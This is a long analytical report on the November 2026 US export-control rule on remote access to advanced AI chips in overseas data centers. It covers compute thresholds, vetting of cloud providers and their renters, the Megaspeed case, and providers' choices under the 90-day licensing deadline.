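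Most providers with more than one site will fall somewhere between these cases. Nearly all of them connect their sites in some way, if only so that customers can use one account. A provider might copy data from Tokyo to Osaka every night as a backup but never move a computing job between them. Morrison Foerster's wording joins the conditions with "and", so replicating data without balancing workloads probably doesn't make the sites a unified whole. The provider would have a weaker argument that the sites are separate if it had the software to move jobs but hadn't used it for this customer.

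A server maker can't tell from a purchase order whether the buyer's data center crosses the threshold. It might know it is sending 50 servers to Osaka without knowing that the buyer also has a site in Tokyo, especially if a competitor supplied the Tokyo site. For an order near the threshold, the server maker would have to ask what other sites the buyer has, how they are connected and what the buyer already rents to restricted-country companies there.

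### Commercial recommender systems

A recommender system predicts what a person will want to see or buy next, usually from what that person and similar people have clicked on. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. BIS puts the term in single quotation marks, which the EAR usually uses for terms defined nearby. According to TechPowerUp, a system that generates text, images, video or code does not qualify for the exemption.

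The exemption depends on what a model produces. It can't depend on whether the customer is training a model, because companies train shopping recommenders as well as chatbots. In earlier guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security described training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while using optimization algorithms to evaluate and improve its output, a description that fits both.

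From outside, recommender and language model workloads can look much alike, since they run on the same chips and often use the same software libraries. Recommenders used to spend much of their time looking up entries in huge tables of users and products, while language models spent theirs on dense matrix arithmetic. A provider could hope to notice this fairly clear difference in its records of memory use and network traffic. But several internet companies now build recommenders on the transformer, the same basic design as a language model, and train them to predict a user's next action much as a language model predicts the next word. Inspecting the customer's data and code would be more reliable, but most customers would object, and many encrypt their data or rent whole machines so that the provider can't look.

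Knowing who the customer is doesn't help much either. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba runs some of the world's largest online stores, so it has an obvious use for recommender systems, but it also develops the Qwen family of language models. A statement that Alibaba was renting chips for its retail business could be true when made and become false the same day if Alibaba switched those chips to work on Qwen.

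Mixed use also complicates the calculation. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 1,000 H100s and uses 600 for recommendations and 400 for a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions. The retailer's total is 6.3 million TPP if the provider can exclude the recommendation work, and 15.8 million if it can't. A cautious provider would run the two kinds of work on separate machines, contractually limit the recommendation machines to that use, and count every chip whose use it could not show. The retailer might also use its recommender to write a short description of each product it suggests. By TechPowerUp's account, the system would then no longer qualify for the exclusion, because it generates text.

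### Whether 12,000,000 is the right number

The case for controlling rented computing power at all is fairly strong if one accepts the controls on chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing restrictions on shipments. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A threshold for rentals addresses only the remotely accessed chips, but the estimate suggests that a control on direct sales misses a great deal.

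A threshold also keeps small customers out of the licensing system. When it tightened the chip controls in October 2023, BIS (2023) wrote that it wanted a calibrated approach that focused on cutting-edge technologies and did not unduly interfere with trade. Reviewing a Chinese startup's one-month rental of 50 chips would be a poor use of a licensing officer's time. The large rentals that worry US officials are far above the threshold. If an eight-chip H100 server costs about $300,000, a cluster at the threshold costs less than $30 million, and Megaspeed's purchases were worth more than 150 times that. BIS could have set the threshold several times higher and still covered the large rentals.

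That is one reason for the industry to ask for a higher threshold. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise in the public comments. The industry's comments on the AI Diffusion Rule suggest how it might argue. SIA (2025), the trade association of the American chip industry, called that rule poorly calibrated and complained that the government had written it without formally consulting companies. Shortly before the November rule, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), who support some restrictions on China, warned in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that badly designed restrictions would damage American interests.

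The best argument for a higher number may be that chips keep getting faster. The threshold allows 757 H100s but only 200 GB300s and perhaps 85 Rubin chips, so within a few years an ordinary commercial customer could cross it with one or two racks. Part of this drop in the number of chips allowed comes from how TPP is calculated. A GB300 chip gets its rating of 60,000 from 4-bit arithmetic, which is most useful for running finished models. At 16 bits, which developers have long used for training, it scores about 40,000. The formula therefore counts it as nearly four H100s, although for some training it performs like two and a half. TPP also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which both affect how well a cluster can train a large model.

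One argument for a lower threshold is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power, so a fixed TPP limit allows more capable models every year, regardless of how the number of chips changes. The government has used smaller quantities before. Under one license exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, a company had to notify BIS before any shipment with an aggregate TPP of 3,200,000 or more, about 200 H100s, according to a legal alert on JD Supra. However, that threshold only triggered a notice requirement, and it applied to sales.

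The larger weakness appears to be that a customer can rent from several providers, and lowering the threshold would do little about that. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated cloud companies, for a total of 3,500 chips, or about 55 million TPP. None of the five would be over the threshold unless their sites were linked. The connections between the companies would be too slow for the developer to easily use all the chips for one training run, but it could run separate experiments on each cluster or serve a finished model from all five. To stop this, BIS would have to count what each customer rents from all providers, and competing cloud companies do not tell one another who their customers are.

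## Vetting the cloud provider and the people who rent from it

The November rule gives server makers a reason to insist that cloud providers tell them who their customers are, which providers are still reluctant to do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires data centers, foundries and chip exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by persons in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

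This duty is wider than the license requirements it supports, which depend on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. If a Singapore company had a 30% Chinese shareholder but no headquarters or parent in China, the exporter would still have to find that shareholder and judge whether it controls the company. In its summary of the rule, BIS doesn't give a minimum ownership percentage or list the documents that would be enough.

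The most detailed published guidance on this vetting is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which predates the rule. Issued in May 2025, it lists eleven red flags and seven due diligence actions for sellers of AI chips and servers. Skipping one of the actions is not in itself a violation, but a company that skipped one and then supplied the wrong customer would struggle to argue that it had not been warned. BIS wrote the guidance mainly to keep chips from training models for weapons or military intelligence, and parts of it no longer fit the current rule.

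A red flag doesn't rule out a sale, but an exporter that can't find a convincing explanation for it should hold the order or apply for a license. A careful server maker would probably make the checks described here, but they are not reported practice at Dell or Supermicro.

### Who owns the buyer and who pays

A server maker would start with the company registry in the buyer's country and work upward through the shareholders. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) advises exporters to trace "ultimate beneficial ownership", meaning the people who ultimately own or profit from a company. Registry extracts for every company in the chain, recent group accounts and a signed statement of where the parent is headquartered would normally be enough. BIS guidance calls for most of this, telling sellers to check the ownership structure and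 date of incorporation and to ask new customers for a copy of their business license.

Registries record where a company is incorporated, but the license requirements depend on where it is headquartered. Several large Chinese internet companies have a holding company in the Cayman Islands and run their business from China, so a Cayman certificate is very weak evidence of where a company is headquartered. A registry may also list a nominee, who holds shares for somebody else.

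If the buyer refuses to identify its parent, or the seller can't work out where the parent has its headquarters, BIS treats that as a red flag, and the seller should hold the shipment. BIS's 2025 Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, was stricter. Under that rule, an exporter that couldn't determine who owned a buyer had to apply for a license, according to JD Supra's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications*. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, so an exporter would now have to check whether it is back in force.

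Most of BIS's other red flags also concern the buyer's identity:

- The buyer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when BIS first restricted them, or has received far more since then.
- It has almost no online presence, or the English version of its website differs suspiciously from the others.
- It gives only a home address for an order too large for personal use, or its office turns out to be a law firm, a virtual office or a shipping company.
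- It shares an address, or has a similar one, with a party on a US government blacklist.
- The party receiving the goods is in a business with no obvious need for so many chips, such as a freight forwarder or a mail center.
- The buyer's address is in a country for which these chips already need a license.

The first of these flags is weak evidence on its own. Much of the demand for AI computing came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so many honest cloud providers are either new or buying far more than they used to. A server maker that held every such order would delay most of its sales. The flag is more useful when combined with another, for example when a new company shares an address with a blacklisted distributor.

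The 2025 guidance doesn't mention the buyer's source of funds, so checking it is mostly good practice, although money may be the best evidence of the "control" that the November rule covers. At roughly $300,000 each, 500 eight-chip H100 servers cost about $150 million. A small cloud provider has to raise that from shareholders, lenders or customers who pay in advance. Audited accounts and loan agreements would usually show where the money came from. They may also help with a later check, because lenders often want to see a signed rental contract, which names the biggest renter, before they pay for the machines. If the money comes from a Hong Kong company that appears nowhere in the buyer's ownership chart, the server maker should pause the sale until it knows why.

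### Whether the site can run the order

BIS advises sellers to get a written attestation that the data center has the infrastructure to run the servers and that the end user is authorized to operate there. It's a red flag if the data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space, or if nobody will give the final installation address. An electricity contract and a lease would support the attestation. BIS also recommends that the supplier visit the site or use an independent auditor.

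Comparing the order with the site's power supply is mainly a way to catch physical smuggling. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 500 of them need about 5 megawatts before cooling. A site with a 2-megawatt connection can run 200 at most. A buyer planning to expand the site should have a construction contract. If it doesn't, the other 300 servers are probably going somewhere else.

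Power also gives a rough idea of how much computing a site could rent out. The 2025 guidance recommends extra scrutiny for data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers. That figure is much too high for the November rule. A site can cross the TPP threshold with 95 H100 servers, which draw about 1 megawatt, or with three GB300 racks, which draw about 0.4 megawatts. A server maker that kept the 10-megawatt cutoff would give no extra scrutiny to a site with nearly ten times the H100s needed to cross the threshold.

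### The provider's customers, and their customers

The server maker needs the cloud provider's customer list to learn who will rent the servers, because ownership and power records can't show this. The list needs to include each customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, the number of chips it can access and the sites where it can access them. A provider that wants to keep names confidential could give each customer a code and have an outside law firm or auditor confirm that customer's details.

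BIS guidance considers it a red flag if a cloud provider "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. It also suggests an attestation that the provider is not giving access to advanced chips for training AI models on behalf of companies from restricted countries. It doesn't go as far as asking for a list of users.

Neither the red flag nor the attestation matches the November rule. The red flag has no minimum size, so a provider that discloses one Chinese customer with 50 chips would trigger it, even though the rental is far below the threshold. The server maker could clear the flag by recording how small the rental is. The attestation is too narrow. It covers training, but the end-use license requirement also covers running finished models, so a provider could truthfully sign the 2025 wording while renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company for its chatbot. A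 server maker that still uses the old form should probably replace it.

A customer list can also reveal that some of the chips in an order have no named customer. Suppose a provider in Osaka orders 400 H100 servers, with 3,200 chips, and its list accounts for only 1,000 of the chips. The other 2,200 are almost three times what one restricted-country company would need to cross the threshold. There may be an innocent reason, since providers often order servers before they have found customers for all of them. The server maker can't vet customers the provider hasn't found yet, but it can ask for the provider's sales forecast and a written promise not to rent significant compute to a restricted-country company without a license. If the provider has evidently promised the unlisted chips to someone but won't say who, the order shouldn't ship.

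Resellers make the list harder to trust. Suppose 1,500 of the Osaka chips are for a six-month-old company in Jakarta with a virtual office and no product of its own. It might be a legitimate reseller, or a shell that a Chinese company uses to rent under another name. A real reseller should be able to show staff, revenue and a breakdown of its own customers by headquarters. If a tenant takes nearly half of a cluster and won't identify its users, that is a good reason to stop.

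The November rule requires data centers to vet their own customers and counts indirect access toward the threshold. BIS's published red flags are about buyers of hardware, but a provider could sensibly apply them to its tenants. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warns that landlords supplying only space and power may also face liability if restricted chips or sanctioned users are present in their buildings, even through a sub-tenant.

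### Contracts and later inspections

BIS suggests that the customer attest that it will comply with the EAR and pass the same requirements on to its own customers. A ban on subletting without consent and a duty to notify the server maker when restricted-country companies reach an agreed amount of computing power are good practice, but go further than the guidance. The agreed amount could be 10,000,000 TPP, or 631 H100s, which leaves some room below the threshold. The server maker would also want the right to inspect the site and refuse further deliveries.

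Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. The law firm suggests that the provider and customer instead promise to give each other the accurate information they need to comply with whatever laws might apply to them, though it admits that this makes the contract less certain.

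Morgan Lewis also warns against relying on standard clauses and self-certifications, since recent enforcement cases show that they can't outweigh other signs of a violation. If the ownership chart suggests a parent company in Shenzhen, a signed statement that the buyer has no Chinese parent doesn't clear the red flag. A buyer that strikes out the inspection clause should have to explain why before anything ships. BIS also treats it as a possible red flag if a buyer is unwilling to give requested attestations.

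After delivery, inspectors can match serial numbers to the machines in the racks to confirm that the servers are still there, and check access logs and billing records to see who has been using them. An auditor who only counts machines could find nothing wrong at a data center that rents all of them to a single Chinese company, and one who only reads the bills could fail to notice that a server is gone. Physical diversion remains a serious concern. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

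BIS recommends site visits to confirm what a data center has attested, but its 2025 guidance sets no schedule for inspections after delivery. The seller still has a practical reason to inspect, because what it learns will affect whether it can lawfully fill the next order. The provider's own duty is firmer, because it may itself need a license if it takes on large Chinese customers.

### When ignorance is a defense

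The server maker sells to the cloud provider, which deals with the renters, and Nvidia is usually one step further back. With some effort, the server maker can establish who owns the cloud provider and whether its site exists, but it relies almost entirely on the provider for information about the renters. It can't see who logs in, and it probably can't discover whether a Malaysian customer on the provider's list passes its access on to a company in Hangzhou. Nvidia knows even less unless the server maker shares what it has learned.

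How much vetting matters depends on the license requirement. Morgan Lewis distinguishes strict-liability controls, which apply regardless of what the exporter knew, from those that depend on knowledge. The destination license requirement appears to be a strict-liability control, and so are the restrictions on companies on the Entity List. If a server maker ships to a Thai-owned data center without a license, showing that it checked every renter doesn't help it.

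The license requirement for restricted-country companies probably also applies regardless of what the exporter knows. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS says the requirement covers items that are "for" such companies and sets no condition about the exporter's knowledge. A seller that misses a Chinese parent after a careful search might still have broken the rules, although BIS would presumably count that care in the seller's favor when deciding on a penalty. This is a strong reason to spend more time on the ownership check than on any other.

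The end-use license requirement depends on the exporter's knowledge. A server maker that asked sensible questions, got plausible answers and found nothing to contradict them should have a good defense if the provider lied. It would lose that defense if, for example, it had told sales staff never to ask about renters, because BIS's 2025 guidance forbids exporters to "self-blind".

BIS also warns in its general guidance on red flags that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's. If a cloud provider tells a salesperson over dinner that its main customer will be a Chinese AI developer, the server maker may have knowledge of this from then on, even if the compliance department never hears about it and whatever the official questionnaire shows.

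BIS has recently shown that it will punish companies even if they weren't certain a violation would occur. Morgan Lewis describes a July 2025 settlement that imposed a $140 million corporate penalty on an exporter for violations based on its "reason to know", including its awareness that a violation was highly probable. It was the first BIS settlement of its kind, and the exporter agreed to plead guilty in a parallel criminal case. The penalty was about the price of the 500-server order above, so a server maker might lose less by turning away a doubtful customer than by supplying it.

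General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids a company from selling, financing, storing, using or servicing an item if it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with the item. A server maker that discovers its machines reached a customer unlawfully may therefore have to stop repairing them, even if it sold them in good faith. This gives sellers an incentive not to inspect machines after delivery, but the ban on self-blinding limits how far they can safely act on it.

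Morgan Lewis recommends a written "high probability" procedure so that a company judges similar facts consistently. The firm acknowledges that many of these judgments will prove wrong, and notes that data centers are neither police forces nor banks. A server maker can't expect to identify every renter, but it can keep a record of what it asked, what it was told and why it believed the answers. It would rely on that record if BIS investigated.

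### The H200 rule as a model

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case licensing of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for customers in China and Macau. To qualify for that review, the exporter has to provide information about the people who will use the chips over the internet.

The H200 rule doesn't apply to server orders for Malaysia or Japan, but it is probably the best available guide to what BIS may ask applicants there.

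| | H200 rule, January 2026 | End-use license requirement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Exports from the United States to users in China or Macau | Exports, reexports and transfers to data centers outside the United States |
| Remote users of concern | Users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or with a headquarters or ultimate parent there | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau |
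| Minimum size | None | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Exporter's task | List the intended remote users for BIS | Find out whether it needs a license |

The exporter must get the list of users from the ultimate consignee or another party that knows who they are. It must also obtain and send to BIS a description of the consignee's know-your-customer procedures, the checks a business makes on its clients' identities. These procedures must keep out military and weapons users and companies on the Entity List. The exporter must also describe the site's physical security.

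If the recipient is a cloud provider, the exporter must verify two further commitments. The provider may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any end user that the application didn't disclose, unless BIS authorizes it. It also may not give prohibited parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. A Malaysian provider that has never tracked where its customers' models go would need new procedures if BIS asked for the same commitments in Malaysia.

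The H200 rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample of each shipment, but the laboratory tests the chips' performance, not whether the customer is honest. BIS relies on the exporter's certification for statements about users and reserves the right to confirm it by any method it considers appropriate.

BIS seems to have underestimated the work involved in each application. It expected the rule to bring 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in the form, but not to collect a list of remote users from a cloud provider and check who owns them.

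The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has asked for more in the past, under a program for approving data center operators in advance that the November rule removed. It required operators to have a record of meeting security standards or a credible plan to meet them. The operator, its parents, its subsidiaries and their staff also had to have no ties to military end users. A server maker preparing for a license application could reasonably collect this information along with the customer list.

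### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that rented Nvidia servers to Alibaba and others, shows how these checks can matter and how long it can take to resolve doubts about a customer. Published figures for its purchases vary widely. Grunewald estimated that it bought at least $4.6 billion worth of servers. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. A headline displayed with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. These figures may measure different things, since a deal can be larger than the deliveries made under it, and some of the servers Megaspeed bought may not have been for Chinese use.

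US authorities allege that Megaspeed diverted advanced AI chips to China. According to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), the Commerce and Justice Departments disclosed that they had checked the company in person in June 2025 with local law enforcement. They also interviewed Alice Huang, whom AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), a Reuters story, describes as accused of ties with Beijing. AsiaOne mentions no finding from the check, so it doesn't show whether any chips were missing.

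Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in the same month, according to US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The timing suggests that the check contributed to the decision. The investigation began in 2024, so Nvidia may have kept supplying Megaspeed for months after that, perhaps without knowing about the investigation.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On November 12, 2026, CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that the company had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story from the same day, reported that Megaspeed welcomed "appropriate scrutiny". A few days later, the company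 said its business was lawful and complied with US export controls.

The census could settle only part of the case. If every server, checked by serial number, is in a rack where Megaspeed says it is, the allegation that servers were physically diverted becomes much weaker, though a count made in late 2026 can't show where a server was in 2024. The census also would not show who used the chips. That might not matter for the earlier rentals, because US export controls did not bar this kind of remote access before November 2026, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains. Nor can a census establish who controlled Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent was in China, suppliers would have needed a license to sell it advanced servers from November 2023, even if the machines never left Singapore.

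The case also raises a possible conflict of interest at Nvidia. AsiaOne reports that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive over allegations that included an affair with Alice Huang, the head of Megaspeed, and that Nvidia reinstated him on November 23. It does not report that he interfered with the vetting of Megaspeed. But if the alleged affair took place, anyone at Nvidia who wanted to stop sales to Megaspeed ultimately answered to a man with a personal tie to its head. Whatever he knew about Megaspeed could also count as Nvidia's knowledge. Good practice would be for people without such a tie to decide whether to sell to the customer, such as a committee of independent directors with outside lawyers.

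Also on November 23, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist. Megaspeed now needs the department's approval to obtain US exports, and AsiaOne expects the department to refuse. A server maker can now flag Megaspeed by checking its name against the list, instead of having to make a difficult judgment. But the blacklisting came 17 months after the in-person check, and until then this list would have given no warning to a seller that only compared its customers' names with government lists.

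The Justice Department is still leading a criminal investigation, and AsiaOne reports no charges against the company. Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on November 24 that the authorities had earlier questioned Alice Huang and released her because there was no basis for further prosecution. The blacklisting restricts new supplies to Megaspeed but does not by itself remove the servers it already has or end its customers' access to them.

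## What cloud providers with Chinese customers must do within 90 days

Some cloud providers, reportedly including Megaspeed, were already renting large clusters to Chinese companies when BIS's November rule took effect. According to Morrison Foerster, § 744.24(b)(3) of the EAR requires a data center that provided significant compute to restricted-country companies before the rule's publication to obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, 2026 (by February 17, 2027) to continue doing so, or "face future export restrictions".

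Press accounts differ on who must meet this deadline. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that cloud providers in the region must prove within 90 days that their end users are not restricted companies. EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) describes a much narrower requirement, a February deadline for existing providers that want to keep offering remote access.

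The text of the rule supports the narrower account. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the deadline for any data center that was already serving such customers on a significant scale and "wishes to continue". A provider in Kuala Lumpur with only Malaysian customers therefore doesn't need a license by February. A provider in Frankfurt that has been renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company needs one if it wants to keep doing so, even though Germany is not among the countries in the halt.

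The wider account may still describe what providers in the region are going through. A server maker has to find out who rents from its buyer, and a bank wants to know that the rental income is lawful. Both could therefore ask the Kuala Lumpur provider for proof, but any deadline they set would be commercial.

Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* that data centers in the four countries must obtain export licenses to get their chips delivered. New deliveries there generally need a license because of their destination, and the 90-day period doesn't change that. A buyer in Malaysia therefore can't expect to receive its halted servers on February 17. BIS could license the order in December or still be refusing it in June. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) calls the suspension temporary, but the February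 deadline doesn't end it.

### What the 90 days protect

The 90 days allow a provider to keep an existing service going but don't appear to allow new hardware. Suppose a Japanese provider has been renting 1,400 H100s to a Chinese AI developer since the summer. If some of the chips fail in December, a supplier that knows about the rental needs a license to ship replacements, because the end-use license requirement has applied to shipments since November 19.

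BIS is less clear about how much the service may change. It refers to continuing "these services", which fits renewing a contract on the same terms better than expanding it. If the provider gave the developer another 500 chips in January, BIS could treat those as a new use that needed a license first. A provider that was renting out only 600 H100s on November 19 was below the threshold and has no grace period, so it would need a license before exceeding the threshold.

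The rule gives providers 90 days to obtain a license. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) also reports this, but AIAIAI.FYI's summary mistakenly gives them 90 days to apply. A provider whose application is still pending on February 17 has not met the condition. BIS would probably be more lenient with a provider that filed in early December than with one that ignored the rule, but a provider can't count on that, and filing in February would leave BIS almost no time to decide.

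The threat of "future export restrictions" is vague. The rule mentions Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions for foreign companies involved in evasion, and a provider that ignored the deadline might face something similar. Either measure could cut the provider off from new American chips.

BIS may have chosen to threaten providers' access to new chips because it has trouble regulating the rental itself. The EAR control exports, reexports and transfers. If the servers arrived in 2025 and have served the same Chinese customer ever since, nothing moves on February 18 and neither the user nor the use changes, so it is hard to identify a transfer that would need a license. If that is right, missing the deadline might not be a violation as an unlicensed shipment is. It could still ruin the business, since a cloud provider's product soon becomes obsolete if it can't buy new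 chips.

### How to apply

An unnamed executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The complaint is understandable, because exporters normally use BIS's general procedure for license applications, in part 748 of the EAR, to describe goods going to a buyer. A cloud provider with an existing rental has no shipment to describe. It would have to work out, for example, whether to list every server its customer can reach and whether to name itself or the customer as the end user.

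The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the rule's purpose in its press release but gave no instructions for applicants. The rule lists telephone numbers and email addresses for two officials, one who takes general questions and one who takes technical ones. A provider that can't tell what to put on the form should probably write to them and keep the reply.

Those officials may not have ready answers, because BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS.

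### The provider's choices

Suppose the Japanese provider's 1,400 H100s are split evenly between Tokyo and Osaka, and its software moves the developer's jobs between the two sites. Each site gives the developer about 11.1 million TPP, but because the sites are linked, they count together as about 22.2 million. The provider has several ways to deal with the deadline.

The provider can apply for a license. This is the only choice that could preserve the whole arrangement, and BIS has promised case-by-case review, which is better for the applicant than a presumption of denial. But BIS may not answer in time, and the provider has to tell the US government what its customer rents, which the customer may object to more than losing some chips.

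The provider can cut the developer back to 757 chips. It could do this in an afternoon by changing a quota, and it could prove the change from its own records. But it would have to find another customer for the other 643 chips, which bring in about $11.3 million a year at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The provider would also be relying on its own view of which chips count, and a limit of 757 leaves no room for error, so a limit of about 600 would be more prudent.

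Separating the sites appears better because each is below the threshold on its own and the provider wouldn't lose any revenue. But the provider would have to actually stop moving jobs and sharing resources between Tokyo and Osaka. Even then, the developer might connect the two clusters with its own software, and BIS could reasonably ask whether anything had changed except who operates the link.

Separation is probably more valuable as a way to keep adding servers for other customers. Once a site crosses the threshold, new servers there appear to need a license even if they are for other customers. A provider that moves its large Chinese customers to one unlinked site could keep expanding its other sites, though it would still need a license for the Chinese customers' site.

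The Bureau of Industry and Security states the recommender exemption immediately after the 90-day deadline, which suggests that a qualifying rental can continue without a license. But the exemption is narrow. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the access must be used exclusively for commercial recommender systems and is subject to reporting requirements, so it doesn't help AI developers. A Chinese online store could use the exemption, but the provider might lose it if the store's engineers tested a chatbot on the same chips, even for a weekend.

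A provider that ends the contract doesn't need a US license, but this is the most expensive choice if the developer occupies most of the cluster, and the developer may sue.

Most providers should probably apply for a license early and prepare to reduce the developer's quota if none has arrived by mid-February. They can restore the quota if BIS later approves the license. This only works if the contract allows the reduction, so providers should start negotiating that term now.

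### China's warning

China objected to the rule before it took effect. On November 17 the Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes. The same day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticized American export controls and promised that China would defend its rights.

A Chinese customer dropped by its provider could sue in a Chinese court under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which forbids organizations and individuals to carry out discriminatory foreign restrictions against Chinese companies. Chinese authorities and courts would decide whether the November rule counts as such a restriction. The risk depends heavily on the provider's assets in China. A Singapore company with none could probably ignore a judgment, while one with a subsidiary in Shanghai could lose property there.

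The provider's contract with its customer may be a more immediate problem. Courts in Singapore and England generally excuse a company from performing a contract if doing so becomes illegal where the work must be done. Renting out servers in Singapore remains legal there, so the American rule might not excuse the provider unless the contract has an export control clause. The vague threat in § 744.24(b)(3) further weakens this defense, because the customer can argue that BIS never prohibited the service.

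One reason to apply for a license before ending a contract is that a provider that is refused can show it tried to keep the customer. If it then has to reduce or end the service, it would do better to rely on a right in the contract than to announce that it is enforcing US policy against a Chinese company.

### Customers who arrive after the servers

The 90-day period applies only to rentals that predate the rule. A provider that takes on a large Chinese customer later is changing the use of its machines, so it needs a license before it gives the customer access. Giving access without one would violate a license requirement, which is more serious than missing the February deadline. The server maker isn't responsible for the change in use if it didn't know about the change when it shipped the machines.

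Morrison Foerster notes that later owners have the same duty. A company that buys a bankrupt provider's servers needs a license to rent them to large Chinese customers, even if it never made any promises to Dell or Nvidia.

A provider could easily miss some changes because they don't involve a new customer. A Singapore startup with 1,500 H100s could become a restricted-country company if a Chinese group bought it. An engineer who linked two sites to balance workloads could push a Chinese customer's total over the threshold. A retailer that used its chips for recommendations could start training a language model on them. Whether the provider needed a license would depend partly on what it knew, but it would have a poor defense if it had never checked.

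Providers could reduce this risk by contractually requiring each customer to report a change of parent company before it happens, and by using software to cap the TPP allocated to restricted-country customers. The software would help most with linked sites, since the engineer who connects them may know nothing about export controls.

### Whether the earlier rentals were legal

A provider that applies for a license must describe a service it was already providing, and the US government may not accept that the service was lawful. In its introduction to the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says a license is already required to ship advanced chips "for" companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. BIS also used the word "for" in its May 2026 guidance.

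The government's best argument against the earlier rentals probably depends on reading "for" broadly. If a Singapore provider bought 2,000 H100s specifically to rent to a Chinese company, the government could argue that the chips were for that company all along. The supplier would then have needed a license when it shipped them, even though the buyer was Singaporean.

Lawyers have good reasons to contest this. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that BIS repeatedly said remote use of a computer was not an export. If renting had already made the chips "for" the renter, BIS would have had much less need of a new end-use requirement. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the rule as closing a loophole, which implies that the earlier rentals were allowed. US courts are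 generally reluctant to let an agency punish conduct without fair warning that it was illegal, and BIS had published opinions suggesting that this conduct was legal.

The 90-day period is some evidence that the providers' service was lawful, since it would be odd to let companies continue an illegal service for three months. But the evidence is limited, because agencies sometimes allow time to wind down conduct without conceding that it was lawful.

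A provider that bought chips for general use and signed a Chinese customer a year later has a strong case, much stronger than one that built a cluster to a Chinese company's specifications with that company's money. If the provider had a Chinese parent, its suppliers needed a license from November 2023 onward regardless of who rented the chips, and the old cloud opinions don't help.

The May 2026 guidance, which let bona fide operators keep using their chips for the time being, offers limited protection. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) reads it as covering data centers whose chips may have arrived without a valid license. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* finds "some comfort" in it, but under the heading "Safe Harbor?". That doubt seems justified, since BIS can withdraw the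 relief. The relief also concerns only the effect of the May guidance, so a provider shouldn't rely on it to continue a large Chinese rental after February 17.

Applying for a license could therefore give BIS evidence about past shipments. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) advises companies that may have violated the rules to consider a voluntary self-disclosure, which can reduce a penalty. That advice predates the November rule, but it suits a provider whose chips came from a sale of doubtful legality. A provider with a good case under the old opinions has less to disclose. It could state in its application that it considers its earlier service lawful, so that BIS can't later present the application as an admission.

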